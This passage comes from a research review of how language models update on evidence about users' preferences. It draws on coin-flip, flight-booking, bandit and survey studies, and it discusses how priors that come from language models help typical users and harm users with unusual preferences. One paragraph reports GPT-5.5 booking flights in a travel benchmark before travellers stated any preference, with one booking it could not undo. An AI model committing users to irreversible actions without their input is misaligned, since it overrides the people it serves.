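Accuracy also depended on how the flips were divided among messages, especially for small models. Qwen 2.5 3B was off by 26 percentage points on average when it received one flip per message, 15 when it received ten at a time, and 18 when it received all 100 in one message. The evidence was the same each time, so a Bayesian learner would have given the same answers.

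A second task is closer to inferring preferences. Samanta and colleagues used real film ratings to build four types of viewer, such as people who like family films. They gave the model each type's average ratings, with titles and genres hidden, and then up to 50 ratings by one new viewer. The model had to identify the viewer's type and predict their rating of another film.

The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's probabilities and those of an exact Bayesian learner, in percentage points.

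| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer, but their rating predictions were further from the Bayesian ones. Overconfidence may account for part of this. Suppose a viewer would give a film three stars with probability 20%, four with 50% and five with 30%. A model that is certain of four stars makes the best single guess, but its prediction is 50 percentage points from the correct probabilities. Some distance is also unavoidable, because the exact learner knew how each type's ratings were spread and the language models knew only the averages. On a less strict measure, the average error in stars, most models improved or stayed level as they saw more ratings.

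There is still evidence that the models did not fully use what they had inferred. Samanta and colleagues told each model which type it had considered most likely, then asked for the rating again. A model that had already used its inference would have gained nothing from this reminder, but several models' predictions improved, by modest and uneven amounts.

### Why the studies disagree

Recommending a flight takes more steps than predicting a coin. To predict a coin, a model only has to track how often heads came up and produce heads at about that rate. To recommend a flight, it has to compare the chosen flight with two rejected ones on four features, infer how much the user cares about each feature, and apply the result to three new flights. A model could do well with coins and still fail at any of the steps in the flight task.

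Results also depend on how researchers obtain a model's prediction. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of 64 coin flips, then either let them continue the series or asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred flips. A Bayesian learner would make the same prediction either way. The researchers measured how far each answer followed the proportion of heads in the series, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The figure was 0.74 when Llama 3.1 8B continued the series, but 0.02 to 0.32 when it and two models from 2025, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, stated an estimate.

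Gupta and colleagues measured how models continue a text, whereas the flight task requires a considered answer. The sound updating in the coin study may therefore partly reflect a skill at continuing patterns that models don't use when they answer a question about the same evidence.

The flight task and BayesBench are also scored differently. Accuracy in the flight task depends only on which flight the model names, so overconfidence doesn't lower the score as long as the model's first choice is right. BayesBench compares whole sets of probabilities and penalises overconfidence. A 70B Llama model can therefore be the best learner in the flight task and still overshoot in BayesBench. Samanta and colleagues themselves call the agreement with Bayes' rule in the coin study "highly circumstantial".

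### How much is earlier evidence worth to a model?

A prediction alone doesn't reveal how firmly a model holds it. Li and colleagues therefore measured how many new observations a belief is worth. They gave a model 64 flips, either as the full series or as a summary of the counts, and then added 16 new flips with a different share of heads. If a is the effect of the old share on the model's final answer and S is the effect of the new share, the old evidence is worth

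16 × a / S

observations. For a Bayesian learner this is exactly 64, whichever form the evidence took.

Suppose half of the 64 old flips and 12 of the 16 new flips were heads. The Bayesian prediction is then 55%. A model that treats the old evidence as worth 20 flips would predict 61%, and one that treats it as worth 151 would predict 52%.

These values are realistic. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the full series was worth between 20 and 53 flips, and the summary was worth between 9 and 151. Larger models did no better, and the largest, Qwen3.5 397B from 2026, was no closer to 64 than the 8B models were.

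The wording of the question had a similar effect. When the prompt stated a probability of heads, no amount of evidence changed the model's answer to one question. For another question with the same Bayesian answer, the model gave the stated probability as much weight as 54 flips. A prior stated in a prompt therefore has no fixed strength. If an assistant stores the note "usually books the cheapest flight" instead of the bookings themselves, the note could influence its answers much more or much less than the bookings would have.

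Written reasoning removed most of the error. When the model wrote down the counts before answering, the 64 flips were worth between 58 and 67 in either form. The final answer followed the written counts even when they were wrong, so the model was relying on what it had written.

### Newer models

The flight results are a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026. Qiu and colleagues tested no models trained to reason at length before answering, and they leave such models to future work. Step-by-step prompting did not help Gemma 2 9B, but that model could not apply preferences even when it was given them. The results on written counts suggest that a model that can reliably work through the comparisons in writing would do much better.

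Studies of other tasks suggest that newer models respond to evidence, though not always in the Bayesian way. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models evidence about scientific hypotheses one piece at a time. It measured how far each model's log-odds changed from their starting point, which separates updating from the prior. Confidence in the correct answer generally rose as evidence accumulated. But for two frontier models, the average change on questions from DepMap, a database of the genes that cancer cells depend on, was small compared with its uncertainty. A large change doesn't necessarily indicate good updating either, because a model that overreacts to all evidence also changes its log-odds a lot.

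*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) asked models to judge court cases as evidence came in. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with those of a Bayesian. But these models discounted weak later evidence if it contradicted strong earlier evidence, and telling them to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the deviations. In the coin study, by contrast, the older evidence lost its influence.

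*PersonaChatBench* (2026) found a different problem in a travel-booking task, in which simulated travellers state their preferences in conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in 2026, recorded a flight in 19 of its 67 first replies, before the traveller had stated any preference. Eleven of those flights were wrong, and only three were the best available. Two other models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, recorded a flight in their first reply nine and eight times, and no other model did so more than four times. On one task, GPT-5.5 failed because it acted on its prior before it had any evidence. It took a $280 flight as the cheapest plausible option and could not change the booking afterwards. On the same task, 18 of the 19 models in the main comparison booked the best flight in an ordinary conversation.

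## What happens to users whose preferences the prior treats as unlikely?

If a model barely updates, its accuracy should depend on how well its prior fits the user. Average accuracy doesn't show this, so Qiu and colleagues also looked at how Gemma 2 9B's accuracy varied from user to user.

### Accuracy and distance from the prior

Qiu and colleagues elicited Gemma's prior and calculated the average weights under it. They then measured how far each simulated user's weights were from that average and fitted a straight line to accuracy after five rounds as a function of that distance. The slope is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, per unit of distance.

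| Recommender | Prior | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | elicited | −10.46 |
| Gemma after oracle teaching | elicited again after training | 0.58 |
| Gemma after Bayesian teaching | elicited again after training | 1.48 |
| Bayesian Assistant | uniform | 1.01 |

Bayesian teaching fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, and oracle teaching fine-tunes it on the flights users chose. The slope after oracle teaching does not differ significantly from zero, but the other three slopes do.

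Qiu and colleagues rescaled the weights before measuring distances, so that sets of weights that always lead to the same choices count as one. They probably divided the weights by the sum of their absolute values. A user who cares only about having few stops then has a weight of −1 on stops, and one who cares equally about all four features has weights of 0.25 or −0.25. They describe dividing by the sum of the weights themselves, but that is impossible for the 84 users whose weights add up to zero, and it would make a traveller who wants short, cheap flights identical to one who wants long, expensive ones.

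Suppose the average under Gemma's prior is −0.3 on stops and 0 on everything else. A user who cares only about having few stops is 0.7 away from that average, and one who cares only about having many stops is 1.3 away. The line has a slope of −10.46 points per unit of distance, so it predicts 6.3 points lower accuracy for the second user. This gap is large, given that Gemma averages 37% on the task and guessing scores 33%.

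The slope is still much shallower than it would be if Gemma simply applied the preferences it states. Its accuracy would then fall from 100% for users with those preferences to 0% for users with the opposite ones. These two groups are at most 2 units apart, so the slope would be roughly −50 or steeper. This fits the earlier finding that Gemma's recommendations often don't follow from its stated beliefs.

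The Bayesian Assistant's prior treats all 624 users as equally likely, so its slope can't show what happens to users the prior considers unlikely. The average weights are zero, and a user's distance from zero depends only on how many features they care about and how evenly. That distance ranges from 0.5 for someone who cares equally about all four features to 1 for someone who cares about just one, so a slope of 1.01 amounts to a difference of about half a percentage point across the whole range. The slopes of different recommenders are hard to compare because their distances are measured from different averages.

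The spread in accuracy between users supports the same conclusion as Gemma's slope. Every recommender's accuracy varied widely between users. As the Bayesian Assistant saw more choices, its accuracy varied less, but the spread hardly changed for the original Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### A user far from Gemma's prior

Qiu and colleagues also plot the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs for the session in which Gemma kept assigning probability to reward functions that the user's choices had ruled out. Both started with poor estimates, the assistant because it had no evidence yet and had spread its probability evenly, and Gemma because it had put much of its probability on the wrong reward functions. Over the next few rounds, the assistant ruled out every reward function that would have led to choices different from the user's, and its probability concentrated around the true one.

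The prior explains why Gemma started poorly but not why Gemma failed to recover. A Bayesian learner with Gemma's prior and the assistant's strict likelihood would also have ruled out each reward function as soon as a choice contradicted it. Qiu and colleagues chose this session as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### When most people want what the model expects

The same weakness barely shows when the users are typical. In the experiment with 500 human users, Qiu and colleagues gave each of 50 lists of flights to ten participants. They also replayed each session in three shuffled orders, in case people paid less attention towards the end.

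The original models did not improve on their good first recommendations. The Bayesian Assistant started without assuming which preferences are common, and its recommendations got better from round to round.

To test whether people's predictable tastes explain the good start, Qiu and colleagues looked at only the simulated users whose reward functions matched ones that participants had stated. Gemma's accuracy was about 60% for this group, compared with 37% for all 624 users. The model was the same and the simulated users never made mistakes, so the difference came from the mix of users. Gemma must therefore score below 37% for some of the users outside the group.

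A company that tested Gemma only on typical customers could therefore conclude that it personalises well, although it hardly adapts at all. The human results don't show directly how participants with rare preferences fared, because Qiu and colleagues broke the results down by how consistently people followed their stated preferences, but not by how common those preferences were.

### When the learner never sees what it missed

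A mistaken prior is harder to correct when the learner sees only the results of its own recommendations. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested language models in this situation with a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward.

Their problem has three options that pay 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main version, each option always pays the same amount. The model makes ten choices, and before each one the prompt lists how often it has picked every option and what the option paid on average. Austin and colleagues changed only the names of the options:

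- *Random strings*, such as "f4tjo5", tell the model nothing.
- *Ranks* are "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward".
- *Adjectives* are words such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful".
- *Meaningful names* require general knowledge. For example, a model that recommends clothes to a customer in a warm place can guess that a tank top will do better than a heavy parka.

In the helpful version, the most attractive name belongs to the best option. In the misleading version, the best and worst options swap names. The table shows the results for clothing recommendations. A score of 0 means the model always picked the best option, and 1 means it always picked the worst.

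| Model | Random strings | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | Clothing names, helpful | Clothing names, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

UCB1, a standard algorithm that uses only the rewards, scores 0.15 in every column. It tries each option once, giving up 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 of the 500 points it could lose, and then stays with the best one.

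When the worst option was named "Highest Reward", OLMo picked it every time. But OLMo explored very little even when the names were random strings, trying only 1.2 of the three options on average. A learner that picks once at random and never switches scores 0.5 on average, close to OLMo's 0.47, so the names mainly determined which option OLMo got stuck on. Qwen3, by contrast, tried all three options when the names were random strings but only 1.3 on average when the names gave misleading ranks, so the prior suppressed exploration that it was capable of.

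The misleading ranks are an extreme test, because they state something false about the options. The clothing names better represent an unusual user, such as a customer in a warm place who wants a parka. They also hurt Gemini's performance, though most of the other misleading names barely affected it.

A low reward can make a model revise its inference. When Austin and colleagues changed the rewards to −25, −50 and −75, OLMo's score with misleading ranks fell from 1.00 to 0.38, even though the gaps between the options stayed the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models compare rewards with a scale learned from their training data. A user who finds the usual recommendation acceptable but would much prefer something else does not give the model such a low reward.

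*Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) gives an example of how this can keep a learner on the worse option. Suppose earlier data put the loss from option A at 0.5 and from option B at 0.6, but B's true loss for this user is 0.4. Option A performs exactly as expected, so a learner that trusts the earlier data has little reason to try B. It ends up with a greater loss than a learner that ignores those data, although A would have been the best choice if the data had been right.

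Austin and colleagues ran only ten repetitions per condition. They also limited OLMo and Qwen3 to 150 tokens (about a hundred words) of reasoning per choice but set no limit for Gemini. This difference may explain part of Gemini's advantage.

### Starting a recommender on a model's guesses

A company can also use a language model's assumptions to give a conventional recommendation algorithm a head start. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jump Start or False Start?* with three surveys in which American adults had chosen between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, between immigrants to admit, or between holiday destinations. A language model answered up to 10,000 similar questions as if it were a respondent. LinUCB, an algorithm that learns weights for the features of people and options, first trained on these synthetic answers. It then tried to pick the options that the real respondents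 had chosen, and kept learning as it did so.

With 10,000 answers from GPT-4o, the algorithm made 11.5% fewer mistakes on the vaccine survey than when it started with no data. Bayley and colleagues then reversed some of GPT-4o's answers to see how much error the method could tolerate. The table shows the change in mistakes compared with starting with no data.

| Answers reversed | 1,000 synthetic answers | 10,000 synthetic answers |
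|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.8% | −11.5% |
| 30% | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| 40% | −2.2% | −3.0% |
| 50% | +3.9% | +7.8% |
| 70% | +7.9% | +32.4% |

Reversing a share p of the answers multiplies the signal in them by 1 − 2p. At 30%, the algorithm starts with weights that are about 40% of the right size, and at 70% its weights point in the wrong direction. At 50%, the answers contain no signal, but the algorithm still treats them as thousands of observations of people who don't care about any of the features. It then needs many real choices to move its weights away from zero.

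Replacing answers with random ones never made the algorithm clearly worse on this survey, even when Bayley and colleagues replaced 70%. They conclude that random errors are fairly harmless. But with two options, a random answer matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% reverses only 35%. The table shows that the algorithm still had an advantage when 30% or 40% of answers were reversed, so the experiment doesn't show that it tolerates random errors better than reversed answers.

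Bayley and colleagues summarise the quality of a starting point in one number:

B₀ = √((θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*))

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ* for the correct ones. The matrix A₀ records how much synthetic evidence the algorithm has about each combination of features, so an error in θ₀ counts for more where there is more of that evidence. In Neath and Langenfeld's terms, B₀ is large when the algorithm is both misguided and stubborn. Bayley and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm's later error is at most B₀ plus a term for the randomness in the real choices.

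B₀ was estimated for four language models on each of three surveys, and the models with lower B₀ always gave the greater benefit. Estimating B₀ requires the real respondents' choices, however, so a company could calculate it only after collecting some data of its own.

Naturally occurring mismatches did much less harm than the artificial ones. The clearest case was Qwen3 8B on the holiday survey, where using its unaltered answers led to between 1.4% and 2.5% more mistakes than starting from nothing, though the margin of error for the largest increase includes zero. The benefit also depended on the model version. Answers from a GPT-3.5 Turbo version about nine months older gave larger improvements on all three surveys, so a model update can unintentionally change a service's prior.

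### The majority's gain and the minority's cost

These results are all averages over users, but a strong prior helps some users at the expense of others. The example with two types of traveller illustrates the size of this effect. As before, each traveller picks the flight that suits their type 80% of the time, and the learner guesses the type it considers more probable.

| Starting odds for "price-minded" | Average number of choices before a time-minded traveller is recognised | Price-minded travellers identified after five choices | Time-minded travellers identified after five choices |
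|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.7 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 9 to 1 | 3.3 | 99.3% | 73.7% |
| 99 to 1 | 6.7 | 99.97% | 32.8% |

The learners with strong priors also identify every price-minded traveller after one choice, while the even-odds learner misidentifies the 20% whose first choice was untypical.

This conflict remains even when the prior is correct. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 travellers are price-minded and the learner's prior matches this. After one choice, 180 price-minded travellers and 80 time-minded ones have picked a fast flight. The learner has the same evidence about all 260, so it has to treat them alike. Recommending cheap flights fails the 80 time-minded travellers, while recommending fast flights fails the 180 price-minded ones.

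Minimising the total number of mistakes means misjudging the 80 and, at this stage, also the 20 time-minded travellers who picked a slow flight, so every mistake falls on the minority. A service might reasonably accept more mistakes overall to spread them more evenly, but that is a decision about fairness that can't be made by improving the statistics. The break-even calculation for the 99-to-1 learner was based only on the total number of mistakes.

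### What a wider prior costs

One remedy is a less confident prior. In the table above, changing the prior odds from 99:1 to 9:1 more than doubles the share of time-minded travellers that the learner identifies after five choices, and lowers the share of price-minded travellers it identifies by less than one percentage point. Changing to even odds raises the share for time-minded travellers by another 20 points but lowers it for price-minded travellers by about five. The first change does little harm in almost any population, while the second is worthwhile only if the minority is large or the service gives extra weight to mistakes about it.

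In the vaccine survey, using fewer synthetic answers weakened the prior, with similar results. With 1,000 answers instead of 10,000, the benefit was about two thirds as large when GPT-4o's answers were unaltered, and the harm was only a quarter as large when 70% of them were reversed.

A wider prior helps only if the learner learns well from the choices it sees. With a model like the original Gemma, a wider prior would deprive typical users of the good recommendations they get and barely help unusual users.

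Nobody can set a language model's prior directly, so it is also unclear how to widen it. Austin and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that the names might be misleading, and an instruction to explore. For OLMo on the clothing task with ranks, this cut the loss from 500 points to 125 when the names were misleading. When they were helpful, it raised the loss from 0 to 80, close to the 75 points lost by trying every option once. With these figures, the longer prompt lowers the average loss if names are misleading more than about 18% of the time.

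The best wording varied. For Gemini with clothing names, the warning alone reduced the loss from 278 points to 90 when the names were misleading, but increased it from 35 to 58 when they were helpful. Adding the instruction to explore raised these losses to 125 and 80, respectively.

Another approach adjusts the model's influence as evidence comes in. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), a language model predicts after each round what reward the options not taken would have given. The algorithm gives these predictions more weight if the model has been well calibrated, and less as real observations accumulate. This limits the damage from bad predictions over a long run, but a poorly framed prompt could still make the results worse than using no model. The method also has to observe some of the model's errors before it can discount them, so it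 does little for a user who makes only a few choices.

### Using the model only for correlations

A model may be wrong about what a user likes but right about which items tend to appeal to the same people. Someone who reads one article about football will probably read others, whether or not most readers care about football. In *Structure, Not Belief*, Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala (2026) use a language model only for its knowledge of how items are related.

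Their method modifies a version of Thompson sampling that draws separately from the posterior for each option. After 30 ordinary rounds, a language model sorts the options into eight groups. From then on, the draws for options in the same group tend to be high or low together. The learner's beliefs about each option still come only from real clicks. A bad grouping can lead it to show the wrong articles, but it can't distort what the learner concludes from a given set of clicks.

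Kakaria and colleagues tested the method on data from Microsoft's news service, using 200 articles and 10,000 rounds in which the learner showed five articles at a time. Regret, the number of clicks lost compared with always showing the best five, fell by 41% relative to ordinary Thompson sampling. When they instead expressed the model's opinion of the articles as a few invented clicks and gave those to the learner, regret rose by 1%. The comparison puts beliefs supplied this way at some disadvantage, because real clicks soon outweigh a few invented ones over 10,000 rounds, whereas the invented clicks could matter a great deal in a session of five choices.

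The method cut regret by 19% on artificial problems, but further tests cast doubt on whether good grouping of the options was the reason. When Kakaria and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that could group the options well or badly, a good grouping reduced regret by 13.9% and a random one by 13.8%. Ordinary Thompson sampling with 40% less randomness in its draws reduced regret more, by 27.1%.

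A random grouping can work because it makes the learner explore less, which happened to help on these problems. If the draws for all options are correlated, each one consists of a shared part and an individual part. The shared part raises or lowers every option equally, so only the individual parts affect which options rank highest, and they vary less than independent draws would.

Kakaria and colleagues argue that the grouping itself matters when the options have real structure, as news articles do. That is plausible, but their news results don't include a random grouping or a less random sampler, so the 41% may have the same explanation.

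When Kakaria and colleagues deliberately grouped the best options with the worst, regret was 16.5% higher than with ordinary Thompson sampling. A safeguard that reduces the correlations when the clicks don't support the grouping cut the increase to 1.8%, but it also lowered the benefit of the language model's own groupings from 19% to 14%. The model supplies its grouping only after 30 rounds, so the method in this form can't help a traveller who books five flights.

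## How much is a good prior worth?

On average, the best prior is the population's distribution of preferences, but a new service has no earlier users to estimate it from. It can pay for a survey, ask a language model, or let users correct its guesses. People predicting a stranger's choices often rely on their own tastes.

### Other people's choices

A population-fitted prior usually comes from a hierarchical Bayes model, which treats each person's weights as a draw from one Gaussian distribution. The model jointly estimates everyone's weights and the Gaussian's mean and covariance (how much the weights vary and how they correlate). The fitted Gaussian then serves as the prior for a new user, and its mean can depend on facts such as age or income.

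*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to neural networks that calculate rewards from images. The researchers used demonstrations of many related tasks, such as fetching a cup and taking it to the bedroom, to learn a starting point for the network. It was chosen so that a few training steps on a new task would produce a reward function that predicts further demonstrations. Taking only a few steps keeps the network close to its starting point, much as a Gaussian prior centred there would. The equivalence is exact for some simple models but rough for deep networks.

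In simulated houses, after five demonstrations of a new task, a network that started with a prior learned from earlier tasks succeeded on 52.3% of the tasks that involved moving an object, compared with 42.4% for a network that started from random weights. On pure navigation, the rates were 90.7% and 87.9%. (Xu and colleagues give overall rates of 77.3% and 65.4%, but the separate rates imply about 72% for their method.) Before any demonstrations, the network with the learned prior succeeded only 20.7% of the time, so the prior helped mostly by letting the network adapt quickly. A network that first learned the best compromise between all the earlier tasks did worse after five demonstrations than the one that started from random weights. In a simpler environment, the network without a prior caught up after about 20 demonstrations.

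### The learner's own tastes

Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, asked 31 hungry participants to bid for snacks and then to learn which snack in each of 20 pairs another person had chosen. Each pair came up 30 times, and the feedback was correct 80% of the time. Participants made fewer mistakes on pairs where they shared the other person's taste, especially early on. The model that best explained their behaviour included a prior based on their own bids:

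P(the other person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (own bid for A − own bid for B)))

Tarantola and colleagues simulated learners who project their own tastes onto others, where a parameter b sets how strongly. With the participants' real tastes, the best value of b improved the first guess by 7.2 percentage points compared with starting from even odds. This advantage almost disappeared once learning had levelled off, and it averaged 0.46 points over the whole session. When the simulations used random tastes instead, relying on one's own tastes did worse than starting from even odds.

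Someone who guesses another person's preferences from their own tastes is relying on a sample of one. Excluding ties, participants had the same preference as the other person in about 62% of the snack pairs. On average, 70% of participants preferred the more popular snack in a pair, so someone who knew which snacks were popular could have guessed better than someone who knew only their own tastes. Participants' first guesses followed popularity as well as their own bids. This effect was weaker in a second group, who did the same task without knowing that the answers were a person's choices.

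### From willingness to pay to a prior

*Agentic-Priors* replaces the survey with a language model, which in most experiments is Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. The model receives a single prompt describing the choice and whatever is known about the user, and it outputs amounts of money. For Swissmetro, the survey about a proposed magnetic train in Switzerland, these amounts are the value of an hour saved and how much more the traveller would pay for an ordinary train or a car than for the Swissmetro if time and cost were the same.

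Suppose the model says 30 francs an hour, and that the options in the survey have standard deviations of 60 minutes in travel time and 50 francs in cost (both invented). The conversion works as follows:

1. Set the weight on cost to −1 per franc.
2. At 30 francs an hour, the weight on time is −0.5 per minute.
3. Multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its feature. This gives −0.5 × 60 = −30 for time and −1 × 50 = −50 for cost, each now per standard deviation instead of per minute or franc.
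4. Divide both by 50, the size of the cost weight. The results are −0.6 for time and −1 for cost.

These become the means of two independent Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1:

time weight ~ N(−0.6, 1), cost weight ~ N(−1, 1)

The model's answer determines only the ratio between the weights. The last step sets their size, which determines how consistently the learner expects people to choose. If two options differ only in price, by 50 francs, the average weights imply that the traveller takes the cheaper one 73% of the time, regardless of the model's answer.

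The prior is also cautious. It gives a 27% probability that the traveller prefers longer journeys and a 16% probability that they prefer to pay more. Suppose one option is an hour faster than another and costs 50 francs more. A traveller with the prior's average weights would pick the faster option 40% of the time, and averaging over the whole prior raises this to 43%.

The standard deviation of 1 came from a separate group of Swissmetro travellers, and *Agentic-Priors* kept it for every other dataset. A dataset on credit cards disguises the actual fees and interest rates, so the model rates each feature from −100 to 100 instead of giving a price.

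### Accuracy before the first choice

The seven datasets each cover 384 to 1,304 people, who made 6 to 17 choices each. All the choices are hypothetical except the London trips. *Agentic-Priors* set aside 100 random people from each dataset as test users and fitted the hierarchical Bayes models to the rest. For each test user, it held back three choices for scoring and revealed the others one at a time, repeating this in five random orders.

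The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly at cold start. The uninformed prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. All the other methods received facts about the user, such as age and income.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Willingness-to-pay prior | AutoElicit | Direct prediction by the language model | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
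| LPMC (London trips) | 21.6 | 61.9 | 45.7 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars (US) | 33.6 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Cars (China) | 36.3 | 43.6 | 44.7 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car (US) | 48.5 | 53.5 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Beer (US) | 35.1 | 48.2 | 35.3 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 62.7 | 65.7 | 56.1 | 74.5 |

The willingness-to-pay prior beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by margins ranging from 5 points on electric cars to 40 on London trips. The two largest gains, on Swissmetro and London trips, are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing there. Compared with random guessing, the gains were about 28 points on Swissmetro and 37 on London trips.

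Facts about the user helped on some datasets. Leaving them out lowered accuracy on London trips from 61.9% to 46.8%, which is unsurprising because they included whether the person had a driving licence and a household car. But on credit cards, leaving out the customer's age, gender and income raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.9%. Much of the prior's value therefore came from the model's general knowledge of the task.

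The choice of language model made little difference to accuracy. On Swissmetro, six other open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters came within two points of Qwen3-32B, and only Gemma 3 12B did clearly worse. *Agentic-Priors* did not test much larger frontier models, whose stated trade-offs might be better.

### Why accuracy and log-loss disagree

The gain in accuracy from a good prior shrinks quickly as the learner observes choices. On London trips, electric cars and beer, the learner with the uninformed prior caught up after a single choice. On the Chinese car survey, the lead fell to between 1 and 3 points. It lasted longer on Swissmetro, US cars and credit cards, where it was still 2 to 4 points after 6, 12 and 11 choices respectively.

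Measured by log-loss, which also reflects the learner's confidence, the advantage on London trips, electric cars and beer lasted beyond the first choice. Suppose two learners both expect a traveller to take the train, one with probability 80% and the other with 40%. If the traveller takes the train, both are correct, but their log-losses are 0.22 and 0.92. A single choice can be enough to make a learner rank the right option first, but not enough to make it as confident in that option as it should be.

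A prior can also improve accuracy with little or no improvement in log-loss. On electric cars, the willingness-to-pay prior was right 5 percentage points more often, but its log-loss was 0.689 compared with 0.697. These correspond to typical probabilities of 50.2% and 49.8% for the car the buyer chose. On the Chinese car survey, the prior was right more often but too confident when it was wrong. Its log-loss was slightly worse than the uninformed prior's (1.150 compared with 1.100), although that difference could be due to chance.

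Which measure is more useful depends on what the assistant does. An assistant that shows one recommendation mainly needs to rank the options correctly, but one that decides whether to book a trip or ask another question needs reliable probabilities.

### How many people is the prior worth?

*Agentic-Priors* also calculates how many people a company would have to survey to get an equally good prior. It fitted hierarchical Bayes models to random surveys of 2 to 400 people and found the survey size at which their cold-start predictions became better than those of the willingness-to-pay prior. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets where that size could be estimated.

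| Dataset | People, by log-loss | People, by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 9.6 (5.8–23) | 5.9 (5.0–19) |
| LPMC (London trips) | 18 (13–21) | fewer than 6 |
| Cars (US) | 7.1 (5.5–8.4) | fewer than 2 |
| Cars (China) | 5.7 (3.9–8.2) | 3.3 (under 2–10) |
| Electric or petrol car (US) | 18 (13–33) | fewer than 3 |
| Beer (US) | 38 (23–65) | 65 (19–432) |
| Credit cards | 12 (9.4–14) | 4.0 (under 2–6.7) |

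Measured by log-loss, the prior is worth about as much as data from 6 to 40 people. It is useful for a service's first few users, but most companies could afford to survey 40 people instead.

The number of people a prior is worth also depends on how well the survey-based model handles small samples. Hierarchical Bayes models fitted to a few people can be badly overconfident, which raises their log-loss. This is why the prior for Chinese car buyers is worth 5.7 people even though its log-loss was no better than the uninformed prior's. A more cautious analysis of the same surveys might outperform the language model with fewer people.

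Language models' priors are similarly modest in value for estimating population averages. Renda and colleagues found that they were worth about five cases. They also compared o4-mini's priors with larger samples. Its prior was more accurate than an estimate from 30 cases on 38% of the health statistics and 9% of the job statistics. On company finance, it was more accurate about half the time whatever the sample size, perhaps because a few very large companies can dominate an average. Adding the prior to 30 cases improved most estimates for finance and jobs, but made no difference overall for health.

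*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) compares a language model's simulated survey answers with people's answers. Suppose 40% of people would answer "yes" to a question, but the model says "yes" 60% of the time. Generating more answers narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure. The method therefore uses earlier questions with known human answers to find the largest number of simulated answers per question at which the intervals still contain the human result for most questions. For yes-or-no questions, that number estimates how many people the model represents, after a correction for how much the method widens the intervals.

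Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o came closest to people on social opinions, while the intervals for students' answers to maths questions were wide for every model. A company could use the method to limit how many synthetic answers it gives a recommendation algorithm, instead of treating 10,000 of them as 10,000 real observations. But the company would first need human answers to similar questions.

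### Where the survey's advantage comes from

A survey improves on both the mean and the covariance of the language model's prior. To separate the two effects, *Agentic-Priors* swapped the covariances of the two priors. At cold start, giving the language model's prior the survey's covariance changed its accuracy by at most two points on any dataset. The gap in the first predictions therefore came from the mean, which holds the trade-offs the model had stated. Once a survey had 25 people, its mean matched or beat the language model's on log-loss on every dataset.

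The covariance matters once the learner has seen some choices, because it determines how evidence about one weight changes the estimates of the others. On credit cards, the willingness-to-pay prior reached 70.9% accuracy after 11 choices. A prior with the survey's covariance and the language model's mean reached 77.5%, close to the full hierarchical Bayes model's 77.9%. The covariance sped up learning on every dataset except Swissmetro.

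Getting a good covariance from the language model itself is harder, because its stated ranges need to be widened about 16-fold. The table shows the results when *Agentic-Priors* widened them on Swissmetro.

| Spread of the prior | Accuracy at cold start | Log-loss at cold start | Log-loss after six choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges as stated | 66.5% | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| Ranges widened 16-fold | 54.7% | 0.975 | 0.618 |
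| Standard deviation of 1 for every weight | 62.5% | 0.853 | 0.624 |

With the stated ranges, the learner made good first guesses but barely learned from later choices. Widening the ranges let it learn but reduced its initial accuracy by 12 points, although the prior's mean stayed the same. A likely reason is that averaging over a very wide prior favours options with extreme features, as happens with the uninformed prior. The best prior could therefore be narrower for a service that sees each customer only once than for one whose customers return.

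### Asking for weights, or for the choice itself

AutoElicit gets the weights directly from a language model, which can greatly reduce the data needed for medical prediction. Capstick and colleagues tested it by predicting urinary tract infections from the records of 78 people with dementia. With an elicited prior, the prediction model reached its best accuracy after only about 15 labelled cases, 220 days earlier in the study than with a standard normal prior. The language model could not have memorised those records because they were private, whereas the seven choice datasets are public, so Qwen3-32B may have been trained on results from them.

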